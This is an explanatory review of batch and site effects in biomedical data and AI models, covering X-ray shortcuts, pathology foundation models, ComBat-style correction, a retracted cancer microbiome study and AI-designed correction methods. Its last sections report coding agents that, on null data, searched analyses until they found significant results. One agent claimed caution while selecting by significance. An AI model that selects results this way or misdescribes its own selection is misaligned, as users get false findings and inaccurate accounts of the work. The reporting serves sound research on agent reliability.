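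They also edited the images. In one test they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had as large an effect on the positive image, and only four did on the negative one. The exact factors mean little because they come from a single pair of images, but a marker should have had no effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds.

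The models also used some genuine signs of disease. When the researchers trained a second kind of network to make negative images look positive, it made the lungs more opaque, as COVID-19 does, but it also changed the markers and borders, which were easier to learn.

Good results at a new hospital would not have ruled out shortcuts either, because a network can recognize a patient's sex, or whether the X-ray beam passed from front to back, at hospitals that were not in its training data. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both data sets, a model that uses sex as a shortcut will still benefit from it at the new hospital. Some of the half of their performance that the models retained may therefore also have come from shortcuts.

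Complete confounding also rules out the popular remedy of training a model so that its features carry no information about the source, because such features would carry no information about the disease either.

### Clues from doctors' decisions

Some shortcuts come from medical practice. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* (Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues, 2019) describes a hip fracture study by Badgeley and colleagues in which the scanner model and an "urgent" mark on the scan both helped an AI model detect fractures. Doctors mark a scan as urgent because they already suspect something serious, so the AI model was partly relying on their suspicion. The paper also mentions a skin cancer model that was more likely to classify a lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler.

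Zech and colleagues point to a similar risk with collapsed lungs, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. Many X-rays labeled "collapsed lung" show the tube, and a model that learned to find tubes would miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, so testing the model at another hospital might well not reveal this shortcut.

### Brain scans after harmonization

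If scanners leave a signature, an obvious response is to make the images look alike before training. Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023), in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, tested how much of the signature this removes. They had 1,880 brain scans from 41 sites, which earlier studies had collected from people with Parkinson's disease and healthy volunteers. They trained a network to name the site from three versions of each scan:

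| Version of the scan | Site named correctly |
|---|---|
| Standard preprocessing only | 85% |
| Brightness values matched to a reference brain | 85% |
| Brightness removed, brain shape kept | 54% |

Matching the brightness made no difference to the overall accuracy. The third version recorded only how much each part of the brain had to stretch or shrink to fit a standard brain, and the network still identified the site in more than half of cases. As a check, the researchers shuffled the scans into ten artificial sites, and accuracy fell to about 10%, the level expected by chance.

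The 54% is harder to interpret than the 85% because a map of brain shape contains both real anatomy and errors from the fitting process, some of which may depend on the scanner. Brains shrink with age, and age contributed significantly to the results for this version, so some of the site signature probably comes from differences in who the sites recruited.

Scanner type and disease status contributed significantly to the results for all three versions. A Parkinson's classifier trained on these scans could therefore reduce its error by recognizing sites, although Souza and colleagues did not test whether one would.

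### Plates and wells

In cell imaging, a model can learn to recognize the plate, much as a model trained on medical scans can learn to recognize the hospital. Suppose a laboratory tests 200 drugs on ten plates, with 20 drugs on each plate and several wells for each drug, and trains a model to name the drug from the image. A model that has learned only to recognize the plate can narrow the choice from 200 drugs to 20, so it will be right 5% of the time instead of 0.5%. This looks like a modest biological signal, and testing the model on other wells from the same plates will give the same accuracy.

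The laboratory could put every drug on every plate, so that the plate no longer predicts the drug. But robots often fill plates from a master copy, which puts each drug in the same well every time. Wells near the edge tend to lose more water to evaporation, and temperature can vary across the plate, so cells may look different depending on where they grew. With 96 drugs in 96 fixed wells arranged in eight rows, a model that recognizes only a well's row can name the drug correctly one time in 12, eight times the chance rate. Testing on a new plate does not reveal this, because the new plate has the same layout, so the laboratory has to move the drugs to different wells.

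Whole experiments can also differ from one another, for instance because the cells came from a different stock or the stain came from a new batch. If the laboratory tests one set of drugs in March and another in June, the month predicts which set was tested.

Researchers often use these images to look for drugs with similar effects, without a classifier. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and researchers treat drugs with nearby embeddings as candidates for sharing a mechanism. Plate effects can make the embeddings of unrelated drugs closer if they shared a plate, and those of the same drug farther apart if it was on two plates.

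### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue, which technicians stain and scan. Since about 2020, developers have trained foundation models on very large collections of these images, without labels, to turn any small patch of a slide into an embedding. To detect a particular cancer, a hospital then needs only a small classifier trained on the embeddings of relatively few labeled slides.

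The embeddings encode the hospital even though the first stage of training uses no disease labels and so doesn't reward the model for recognizing a high-risk hospital. This kind of training rewards a model for capturing whatever recurs in the images, and a laboratory's stain and scanner affect every slide it produces.

Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, examined nine histopathology foundation models. Using the models' embeddings, a simple classifier identified which of two Dutch hospitals an image patch came from with almost perfect accuracy. For lung cancer slides from five sources, accuracy was above 90% with most models. After stain normalization, which adjusts the colors of each patch to a common standard, accuracy with most models was still above 97% for the two hospitals and above 80% for the five sources.

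The team then tested whether a tumor classifier would use the signature. Each training set had 30,000 patches from the two Dutch hospitals, half of them cancerous. In the balanced set, each hospital supplied half of the cancerous patches. In the other sets, the first hospital supplied 67%, 83% or all of the cancerous patches and correspondingly fewer of the normal ones. In the test set, all the cancerous patches came from the second hospital and all the normal ones from the first, the reverse of the most extreme training set.

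Accuracy was above 90% after balanced training, dropped significantly at 83% overlap between hospital and label, and fell below 50%, worse than guessing, when the two coincided completely. Stain normalization helped somewhat, but accuracy in the completely confounded case stayed below chance. The test is deliberately harsh because it reverses the pairing of hospital and label, so a classifier that relied only on the hospital would get every patch wrong. Errors at a real new hospital would be less systematic.

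de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, proposed a measure that needs no tumor classifier. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings. The robustness index is the number of these neighbors with the same cancer type, divided by the number from the same medical center. Of ten models, only one, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. The lowest of the well-known models, Phikon-v2, scored 0.74, which was less than its predecessor Phikon at 0.84.

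They also examined patches that were misclassified because their neighbors had a different cancer type. If the center were irrelevant, one in five of those neighbors would have come from the same center as the patch. With Phikon-v2, the closest one came from the same center more than 95% of the time.

In June 2026 members of both teams published PathoROB, a public benchmark with about 100,000 patches from 34 medical centers. BIFOLD, the Berlin institute that led the work, reports that simple classifiers could identify the center from the embeddings of 20 models with 88 to 98% accuracy. All 20 models had robustness deficits. In one case a classifier confidently labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that had supplied healthy tissue in training.

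An embedding can hold both the center and the disease, so recognizing the center isn't harmful in itself. The harm depends on which has more influence when they conflict. PathoROB therefore uses a revised robustness index, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts a patch's neighbors only if they share its tissue class or its center, but not both. But *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) found that on one of the benchmark's data sets, more than half of the patches had no such neighbors within the range the index covers, so those patches didn't count toward the score.

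Their alternative gives every patch a score. It takes the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same class from another center, d(biology), and the average distance to the five nearest with a different class from the same center, d(center). The score is

margin = (d(center) − d(biology)) / (d(center) + d(biology))

The margin is positive when the tissue matters more than the center, and negative when the center matters more. At −0.2, for example, patches of the wrong tissue from the same center are a third closer than patches of the right tissue from other centers.

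On lymph node slides from Dutch hospitals, the median margins of 20 models ranged from −0.44 to 0.20. Thirteen were positive, but even the best models had many patches with negative margins. Grisi and colleagues also trained tumor classifiers on data with an increasingly strong link between center and label, much as Kömen's team had done. Models with higher margins lost less accuracy (rank correlation 0.88). For centers outside the training data, where other differences also affect the results, the correlation was 0.64.

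Single-cell biologists have used related metrics for longer. Two of these metrics, kBET and LISI, measure how thoroughly cells from different batches mix in an embedding. Like the robustness index, they use the labels of neighbors but not their distances.

### Whether more varied training data solves the problem

*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* sets out a natural reply to these findings. Foundation models learn from slides that come from many laboratories, scanners and staining protocols, so they should depend less on any one of them. Four of the models that Kömen's team examined make it possible to check this, because Grisi and colleagues later tested them on the lymph node slides:

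| Model | Slides used in training | Accuracy in naming the center | Median margin | Patches with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 6,000 | 100% | −0.20 | 91% |
| UNI | 100,000 | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 99.0% | 0.01 | 47% |
| Virchow | 1,500,000 | 94.4% | 0.16 | 22% |

The reply is largely right about the direction. Across the four models, robustness rises with the number of training slides at every step, although the models also differ in size and training method. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a test of prostate cancer models, cites a broader analysis by Kömen's team that found a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness across 20 models. BIFOLD also reports that larger models with more diverse training data and models that also learn from text reports did best.

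Virchow was trained on 1.5 million slides, 250 times as many as Phikon, yet the center remained easy to identify, and for more than a fifth of the patches it had at least as much influence as the tissue. Nobody knows whether another 250-fold increase would remove the center's remaining influence, or whether that many slides could be found.

Larger models and datasets seem to help less than more varied training data. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested twelve pathology foundation models on eleven realistic image disturbances. The gains over older networks were real, but they diminished as models grew, and some mid-sized models matched or beat the largest. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (2025) suggests that the diversity of the training data matters more than its volume.

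Grisi and colleagues included a general model trained on natural images as a control. Its median margin was 0.05, higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology models. Specialized training had therefore often made the hospital more influential relative to the disease, which suggests that more pathology data may not be enough to fix the problem. The general model isn't a better choice, though, because it was worse than all the pathology models at recognizing tumors.

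Training aimed at the problem may achieve more than additional slides. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, gave ten existing models further training to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. The models' average score on PathoROB's index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and their overall ranking on tests of medical usefulness improved too. Before the extra training, Phikon-v2's embeddings of the lymph node slides clustered by medical center, with no relation to cancer. Afterwards they clustered by cancer, with almost no relation to the center, even though the extra training had used no slides from those centers. The researchers work for a company, Waiv, that has released two of the improved models. The method did not fix every model, as Phikon's index on the same slides rose only from 0.01 to 0.24.

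Better embeddings make the hospital less conspicuous, but they don't change the labeled data later used to train a classifier. If most of the cancer in those data comes from one hospital, p₁ − p₀ is still large and recognizing the hospital still lowers the error. Adding labeled data from more hospitals can even create the problem, as it did when Zech's team pooled two sources with very different pneumonia rates. The model trained on the pooled data also had the highest AUC in Indiana, 0.815 compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for the models trained on one source, but Indiana had so few cases that the improvement is uncertain. The added data may have improved the model while making its test result on the pooled data far too optimistic.

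Other models hold up well. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found encouraging robustness in several foundation models for soft tissue tumors, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied stains. In *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025) adapted a foundation model to predict a lung cancer mutation from ordinary slides. Its AUC was 0.847 on new slides from the hospital that supplied the training data and 0.870 on slides from elsewhere. In a trial that ran on the first hospital's incoming cases without affecting treatment, it was 0.890.

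These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the test at the first hospital included metastases, on which the model does much worse than on primary tumors, while the trial covered only primary tumors. Results at the outside sources also varied, from 0.772 to 0.884, and the lower ones each came from fewer than 100 slides. Even so, the results show no sign of the collapse that DeGrave's team found. This may be partly because all 5,174 labeled training slides came from a single hospital, so recognizing the hospital could not help the model predict the mutation, although differences between scanners or years within that hospital still could have.

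## How batch correction works and when it creates false results

The pathology teams tried to build models that depend less on which hospital the data came from. Researchers who work with tables of numbers, such as gene activity or brain measurements, more often estimate the batch effect and remove it from the data. The main methods do this well when the study groups are balanced across batches. In an unbalanced design, a correction can erase a real difference between the groups or create a false one.

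### Batch as a term in a regression

The simplest method is the regression described earlier, which estimates group and batch effects together without changing the data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation*, call it one-step correction because one model both corrects for batch and tests for group differences.

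Including a batch term in the statistical model works well for testing one gene after another. But a project may also need to group similar samples or train a classifier, and much of the software for these tasks doesn't accept a batch term. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015) also point out in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* that in some teams, one person prepares the data and another analyzes them. Both situations favor two-step correction, in which researchers first produce a cleaned table and then analyze it as if there had never been any batches.

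### ComBat

ComBat, published in 2007, is one of the most widely used two-step methods. Its model for one gene in one sample is

Y = α + Xβ + γ + δε

Here α is the gene's average activity, Xβ is the effect of known characteristics such as disease, and ε is the variation between individuals. The batch enters twice: γ shifts the gene's values in that batch, and δ stretches or compresses their spread. Each gene has its own γ and δ in every batch. The calculation has three steps, which *ComBat‐Predict Enhances Generalizability of Neuroimaging Models to New Sites* sets out:

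1. For each gene, subtract the average and the estimated effect of the known characteristics, then divide by the standard deviation σ. The result, Z, is on the same scale for all genes.
2. Estimate each batch's shift and scale for each gene, and improve these estimates with information from the other genes.
3. Remove the shift and scale, and restore the rest:

corrected value = (σ/δ)(Z − γ) + α + Xβ

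The second step is what made ComBat useful for small studies. With four or five samples in a batch, a gene's average can easily be high by chance. Older methods often needed more than 25 samples per batch, according to Boston University's *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*, and most microarray studies were much smaller. ComBat therefore moves each gene's estimated shift toward the average shift of all genes in the batch:

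pooled shift = (nτ² × own shift + δ² × average shift) / (nτ² + δ²)

In this formula, n is the number of samples in the batch, and τ² is the variance of the shifts from gene to gene. Suppose a gene's own shift is 3, the average shift is 1, τ² is 0.25 and δ² is 1. With four samples, the pooled shift is 2, halfway between the gene's own shift and the average. With 40 samples, it is 2.8, because there is much more evidence about this gene.

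*AutoComBat* notes that pooling assumes a batch affects different genes in similar ways. If the gene in the example really shifted by 3, the correction with four samples leaves a third of its batch effect in place.

### Batches that nobody recorded

Regression and ComBat both require a record of which sample was in which batch, but surrogate variable analysis (SVA) doesn't. SVA first removes the variation in each gene's measurements that the study groups explain, then searches the remainder for patterns that many genes share. For instance, if several hundred genes all have high readings in the same eleven samples, those samples may have spent a day on the bench before processing. Each pattern becomes a surrogate variable, with one number per sample, which the analyst can add to a regression like a batch term.

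SVA assumes that such patterns are unwanted, but they may be biology that nobody was looking for, such as an undiscovered subtype of the disease. *Blind estimation and correction of microarray batch effect* warns that SVA can remove important differences of this kind.

### Matching cells across batches

Single-cell sequencing measures gene activity in thousands of individual cells. Batches often contain different mixtures of cell types, so subtracting each batch's average would also remove some of the difference in gene activity that comes from the mixture. Alignment methods instead match similar cells across batches.

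One method finds mutual nearest neighbors, which are pairs of cells from two batches that are each other's closest match in the other batch. The two cells in a pair are probably the same type, so the difference between them estimates the batch effect. The method averages these differences over many nearby pairs and subtracts the result. Another method, BBKNN, builds a graph that links each cell to its nearest neighbors, without changing the measurements. An ordinary graph would mostly link cells from the same batch, so BBKNN forces links between batches by picking the same number of neighbors from every batch.

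Both approaches assume that the batches share cell types and that the batch effect is smaller than the differences between cell types. If a cell type occurs in only one batch, BBKNN still links its cells to the nearest cells in the other batches, which are of a different type.

### Why complete confounding defeats every method

When all patients are in one batch and all controls in another, a regression cannot estimate separate effects for batch and study group. With such data, the standard ComBat program stops if the analyst includes the study group, and it shows an error message that recommends leaving the group out. Anyone who follows this advice gets a table in which patients and controls have nearly the same average for every gene, whether or not the disease has an effect.

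When patients and controls are processed in separate batches, surrogate variable analysis (SVA) leaves the batch shift in the disease estimate. Its first step sets aside all variation that the groups explain, including the batch shift, so its search for hidden factors can't detect the shift. Alignment methods make the opposite error because they match patients' cells with controls' cells and remove the differences between them, including any change that the disease caused.

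If the recorded numbers would be the same whether the disease or the batch caused the difference, no correction method, however sophisticated, can separate the two using those numbers alone. Separating them requires outside information, such as a reference sample measured in every batch.

### How correction removes real differences

Partial confounding leaves some information for separating the batch effect from the group difference, but a correction can still fail to use it. The crudest method subtracts each batch's average and ignores the groups. In the earlier design, one batch has nine patients and three controls, and the other has the reverse. If the disease raises a gene's level from 0 to 1 and there is no batch effect, the batch averages are 0.75 and 0.25 because the first batch has more patients. After the subtraction, patients average 0.375 and controls −0.375, so the difference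 has shrunk from 1 to 0.75.

For two equal groups in two equal batches, correction leaves a fraction 1 − r² of any real difference between the groups, where r is the correlation between group and batch.

With three groups, the same subtraction can also create differences. Nygaard and colleagues simulated a gene with the same true average in two groups and a lower one in the third. After they centered each batch, all three groups appeared to differ. The third group's low values pulled one batch's average down more than the other's, so the subtraction moved the first two groups by different amounts.

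### How correction creates false differences

The usual remedy is to protect the group label by estimating the effects of group and batch together, then subtracting only the batch effect. In ComBat, this means including the study group in X. This prevents the shrinkage, and ComBat's developers recommended it for years, but Nygaard and colleagues showed that it leads to exaggerated confidence in the results of later tests.

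An estimated batch effect is never exactly right. Suppose the estimate for a batch is 0.3 too low, so every sample in it remains 0.3 too high after correction. If the batch contains 18 of the study's 20 cases and 2 of its 20 controls, the error raises the average by 0.27 for cases but only 0.03 for controls. The standard error in a one-step analysis allows for this possibility, but the one in a two-step analysis doesn't, because the second step treats the corrected values as independent measurements with no batch error left.

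Nygaard and colleagues also give a formula for how much the confidence is exaggerated. A batch with a cases and c controls contributes ac/(a + c) to the effective sample size. Here each of the two batches contributes 18 × 2/20 = 1.8, for a total of 3.6. A test that ignores the batches uses 20 × 20/40 = 10, which is almost three times the true value. The ratio of 3.6 to 10 is 0.36, which is again 1 − r².

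The table shows both failures for 20 cases and 20 controls in two equal batches. The values in the last column are approximate and come from applying the formula to a correction without pooling.

| Cases / controls in the first batch | What remains of a real difference of 1 if the correction ignores the groups | Unaffected genes with p below 0.05 if the correction protects the groups |
|---|---|---|
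| 10 / 10 | 1 | 5% |
| 15 / 5 | 0.75 | 9% |
| 18 / 2 | 0.36 | 24% |
| 19 / 1 | 0.19 | 39% |

The error is relatively larger at stricter thresholds. In the 18-and-2 design, about 2 of 20,000 unaffected genes should pass a threshold of 0.0001, but about 390 pass after a correction that protects the groups.

Nygaard and colleagues checked the argument with random numbers. They took a worked example from the manual of the ComBat software, kept its arrangement of groups and batches, and replaced the real data with noise. No gene truly differed between the groups, yet small p-values were far too common. In a second simulation, they divided two groups between two batches in ratios of 5:1 and 1:5, and added batch effects to a tenth of 20,000 genes. The excess of small p-values persisted when they increased the sample from 12 to 120 and then to 1,200.

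They also reanalyzed two published experiments. One compared cells treated with a multiple sclerosis drug, Copaxone, with cells treated with a generic version, and several of its batches contained only one of the two. When they ran ComBat with the treatment protected, 2,011 genes differed between the drugs. When they used the uncorrected data and included batch in the regression, 11 genes differed. The original study had prepared its data differently, so 2,011 is not its published result. The true number may be higher than 11, because such an unbalanced design has little power to detect real effects.

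In the second experiment, which came from the paper that introduced ComBat, the count fell from 1,003 to 377. The design was only mildly unbalanced, and its effective sample size by the formula was still about 95% of the nominal one, so this kind of overconfidence probably explains only part of the drop.

Li and colleagues, who include ComBat's first author, accept the criticism. They add that correction can also hide real effects when batches differ greatly in spread. Their solution is to calculate how the correction has made the samples depend on one another and to account for this in the second step. Nygaard and colleagues prefer the simpler approach of keeping batch in the final model. Where that is impossible, they suggest treating the results as a ranked list of candidates and giving less weight to the p-values.

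It is hard to know how many published results this affects. In a check of some of the 466 articles that had cited ComBat, most descriptions of the correction were a sentence or two long, and they often didn't say whether the group label had been protected.

### Leakage through joint correction

A test of a predictive model is informative only if the test samples had no influence on the model. Leakage occurs when they did. Batch correction can easily cause leakage because it is convenient to correct the whole table before splitting it into training and test sets.

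A milder kind of leakage occurs when joint correction uses the average of the test samples, without using diagnoses, to align them with the training samples. A hospital that applies the model to a single new patient has no such average, so the model is tested under conditions that won't hold in practice. For example, *Whole blood transcriptome analysis in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* combined its training and test sets, applied SVA to both, and then looked for genes in one set that could be confirmed in the other. The findings may well be real, but the confirmation was not fully independent.

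Leakage is more serious if the correction is also set to preserve differences between diagnoses. ComBat's first step subtracts the estimated disease effect from each patient's data, and its last step adds it back. If the batch has normal spread (δ = 1), the subtraction and addition cancel. If its spread is twice the normal (δ = 2), the second step halves everything left after the subtraction, but the last step still adds back the full disease effect. Half of the resulting difference between patients and controls then comes from the diagnosis the analyst entered. A test patient's corrected data therefore contain part of the answer the model is supposed to predict.

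The safer procedure is to fit the correction on the training data and apply it unchanged to the test data. This works for batches that also appear in the training data, but a new hospital has its own shift and scale, which the analyst has to estimate from its samples without using their diagnoses. *ComBat‐Predict Enhances Generalizability of Neuroimaging Models to New Sites* tries to extend ComBat to new sites. Standard SVA is poorly suited to this because the analyst has to recompute it for each new data set.

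### Bacteria in tumors

*Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Knight and colleagues, Nature, 2020) reported that most major types of cancer have their own microbial signature. The study used 18,116 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of sequenced tumors, normal tissue and blood. Scientists had sequenced these samples to study human DNA and RNA, but some of the reads (the short sequences that a sequencing machine produces) seemed to come from bacteria and viruses. Poore's team trained models to identify the cancer type from the microbial counts, and most were 95 to 100% accurate. Some needed only blood samples, which raised hopes for a blood test, and the study was central to the founding of the company Micronoma.

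Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, traced the results to two separate errors. They became suspicious because the models relied on organisms that made no sense in human disease, including some known only from the ocean or extreme environments.

The first error was in the counts. Poore's team had kept the reads that did not match the human genome, but this filter left an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million human reads per sample in the three cancers Gihawi's team checked. Poore's team then compared the reads with a database of microbial genomes. Some of these genomes were unfinished drafts that contained stretches of human DNA by mistake, and the database did not include the human genome, so human reads could match only the mislabeled stretches. The original data showed an average of 560,000 *Streptococcus* reads per bladder cancer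 sample, while Gihawi's team found 36. In one tumor they examined closely, 98% of the reads that matched *Streptococcus* were human.

Wrong counts alone don't explain near-perfect classification, so Gihawi's team looked at the normalization, a two-part procedure called Voom-SNM that was meant to remove batch effects. Hepandensovirus, which infects shrimp, was the most important feature for recognizing a cancer of the adrenal gland. In the raw data, only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from this virus, and it had two. After normalization, 71 of the 79 adrenal cancers had the value 3.078874655. Only 77 of the other samples had a value that low, so a simple cutoff could separate the adrenal cancers from almost everything else.

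Gihawi and colleagues then built a data set from samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero. They replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalized values and ran the original team's code on 12,803 tumors. For the typical cancer type, the resulting model recognized 94% of the tumors of that type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. Fourteen of the 32 models did at least as well as the published ones. The normalization must have created this signal, because the raw data contained none.

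Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, defended the original conclusion. They made four main points:

- The normalization had no access to the cancer type.
- Within each sequencing center, models trained on raw data performed as well as models trained on normalized data and relied on similar microbes.
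- Only about 1% of the genomes in the database contained human sequence, and the results within centers held up after the removal of every affected genus.
- Cancer types still differed when they repeated the analysis with their critics' own methods. Those methods relied on a more complete human genome that had not existed in 2020.

The first point may be true without settling the matter. A correction subtracts a different estimate for each center, so it can turn identical zeros into different numbers. If some centers handled mostly certain cancers, those numbers would also indicate the cancer type, even though no one had supplied it. Gihawi's team could not say exactly where the normalization went wrong, so this explanation is unconfirmed. But the possibility weakens the second point, because a comparison within each center could not detect an effect that is the same for every sample there.

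The raw data can also separate cancers for reasons unrelated to microbes, such as leftover human reads or differences between the hospitals that supplied the tissue. The original team's method was excusable given the missing genome, but that doesn't make the counts correct. The team's own later work had already lowered the microbial share of all reads from 2.5% to 0.08%.

Nature retracted the paper in June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. After expert review of the criticism and the reply, the editors found that "the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported", according to *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* in Retraction Watch (2024). Other papers had cited it 610 times by then. Knight said the retraction was warranted but that the major conclusions were true, according to *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*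 in Becker's Hospital Review.

At least a dozen other studies had used the same data. One was retracted in 2025, and its *Retraction Note* explains that the researchers could not reproduce their results with an updated method. *Intratumoral bacteria are immunosuppressive and promote immunotherapy resistance* compared the bacteria that different methods found in head and neck tumors with those found by an independent laboratory technique. The correlation was −0.03 for Poore's method and 0.73 for another.

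Some tumors contain bacteria, and the public data still hold some usable information about them. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* found many reported links unreliable but identified one bacterium, *Streptococcus anginosus*, that made oral cancer cells grow faster in the laboratory.

### Correction methods designed by AI

AI systems now design batch correction methods. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature in May 2026, describes a Google system called ERA. A language model writes a program, and the system runs and scores it. The model then rewrites an earlier program, usually one with a high score but sometimes one that the system has explored less, and the cycle repeats. For single-cell batch correction, each search covered 500 programs and took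 about seven hours.

The final test was OpenProblems, a public benchmark with six data sets and 1.7 million human and mouse cells. Its 13 metrics measure how well a method mixes the batches and how well it preserves biological differences. For each metric and data set, the result is scaled so that the worst result from a group of control methods is 0 and the best is 1. The overall score is the average of all 78 scaled results, with zero for any result a method fails to produce.

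With no guidance, ERA produced a method much like ComBat that beat the leaderboard. The best result came from a search with instructions to implement BBKNN. At the 429th attempt, the language model added ComBat as a first stage. ComBat removes the overall differences between batches, and BBKNN then links similar cells across them to deal with local differences. The combination scored 14% higher than ComBat, the best published method. It did at least as well as the published version of BBKNN on every data set and on 11 of the 13 metrics. Adding ComBat to the published version of BBKNN also improved it, so the gain came largely from combining the two methods and not from details of the code. In total, ERA produced 87 methods, 40 of which beat everything on the leaderboard.

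Aygün's team took sensible precautions. ERA developed its methods on a separate data set, so it could not tailor them to the test data. The team also excluded a published method that learns from cell-type labels, because the metrics use the same labels. In the commentary *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), a bioinformatician considers the gains real but warns that a high-ranking method doesn't always do well in applied work. In a later comparison, GPT-5 did at least as well as ERA on this task by simply making many independent attempts.

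The separate data set protects against tailoring a method to particular cells, but not against tailoring it to the metrics. The language model had the code for the metrics in its instructions, and the final test used the same metrics. These metrics define biology largely by cell type, which limits what the score can show. The benchmark's example of the best possible performance is an artificial data set that places each cell according to its type and adds a little random noise, so it contains no real differences among cells of the same type. If a disease changed every T cell in the same way, a method could erase the change and still score very well.

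The search also did not reward methods for preserving such a change, because ERA's development data set contained only healthy cells. The metrics also don't measure whether later tests on the corrected data would give valid p-values, which is the problem Nygaard's team found. A high score is good evidence that a method can combine healthy samples into a map of known cell types, but researchers need a different test if they want to compare patients with controls. They could add a known difference to some of the cells, spread the groups unevenly across batches, and measure how much of the difference remains after correction.

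## How an artifact can pass through an AI research agent

ERA, the Google system that designed new correction methods, produced tools for scientists to apply. A research agent also chooses which groups to compare, runs the comparison and writes up what it means, often starting from a table that somebody else prepared. The argument that such agents will repeat the errors of the biomedical record has four steps:

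1. The data that agents analyze contain batch and site effects, which often overlap with the comparison of interest.
2. Agents use the same tests, regressions and classifiers as people do, so the same data mislead them in the same way.
3. People uncovered the known artifacts with information or suspicions from outside the analysis, which an agent may lack or never look for.
4. Agents produce more analyses with less supervision, so more false findings get through.

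There is little doubt that agents reanalyzing published studies will encounter batch effects. The 2010 survey team found them in all nine data sets it examined, and these agents draw on the same kinds of archive. The methods' shared weakness also applies when agents use them, because the bias g(p₁ − p₀) depends on the design and not on who runs the analysis. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents look for outside information and what happens when they work quickly and mostly alone.

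### Four routes into the report

Suppose a user gives an agent protein measurements from 100 patients and 100 controls and asks what distinguishes the two groups. The laboratory processed samples from 80 of the patients and 20 of the controls in spring, and the rest in autumn. For many of the proteins, the spring readings are one standard deviation too high. None of the proteins is related to the disease.

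The agent may train a model to predict who is ill. A model that detects only the season has an AUC of 0.5 + (0.8 − 0.2)/2, or 0.8. The agent follows standard practice and tests the model on randomly held-out samples. These come from the same two seasons, so the AUC is again about 0.8, and the agent reports a promising blood test.

The agent may instead compare patients with controls one protein at a time. For an affected protein, the false difference is 0.6 standard deviations, and an ordinary t-test gives a p-value of about 0.0001. The test is valid and the code can be flawless, but the contrast is largely a comparison of spring with autumn. A reviewer who checks only the code won't find this fault.

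An agent can also try many pipelines and keep the one that scores best. If only one of them adjusts for season, its AUC falls to about 0.5 while the others stay near 0.8. The agent then discards the only pipeline that removed the artifact, because choosing by score favors pipelines that keep it.

Finally, the agent may offer a plausible biological explanation for the difference. If the spring samples stood longer before processing, proteins that leak from damaged blood cells might be higher in the patients, and the agent could propose that the disease damages blood cells. This explanation adds no evidence, but it makes the result easier to believe. One report can easily have all four problems.

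### The arithmetic of search

An agent that tries many analyses can get a false positive even without a batch effect. When there is no real effect, a test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive, so 20 independent tests have a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one. The chance is 23% with five tests and 95% with 60. Different analyses of the same data aren't independent and tend to produce false positives together, so the true figure for 20 pipelines is usually lower than 64%.

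In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four current agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. An analyst would need about 15 independent tests to reach 54%, 41 to reach 88% and 76 to reach 98%.

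The request invited a search, so these are not error rates for ordinary work. Agents also tried to correct their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't fix the problem because they had decided which tests to count after seeing the data.

An agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of the result, and Gunsilius and colleagues propose a remedy that uses this. They rerun the agent on many random subsamples of the data and count how often it chooses the same analysis. Suppose it does so twice as often when that analysis has a p-value of 0.03 or less as it does overall. By Bayes' rule, such p-values are then twice as common among its reported results as they should be, so a reported 0.03 becomes 0.06. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings back to near 5%.

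The amount of selection varied widely. On data from a well-known minimum wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. GPT-6-Luna, working on survey data about immigration, explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. An agent's statements about its own caution are therefore poor evidence of how it selected a result.

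### Why artifacts are worse than chance findings

A chance finding tends to disappear in other data. Suppose the agent in the protein example randomly splits its 200 samples in half. A protein that looked significant in one half by luck has a 2.5% chance of being significant in the same direction in the other half. For a protein with the seasonal shift, the chance is about 80%, because both halves contain the same imbalance. The agent could reasonably describe such a protein as replicated.

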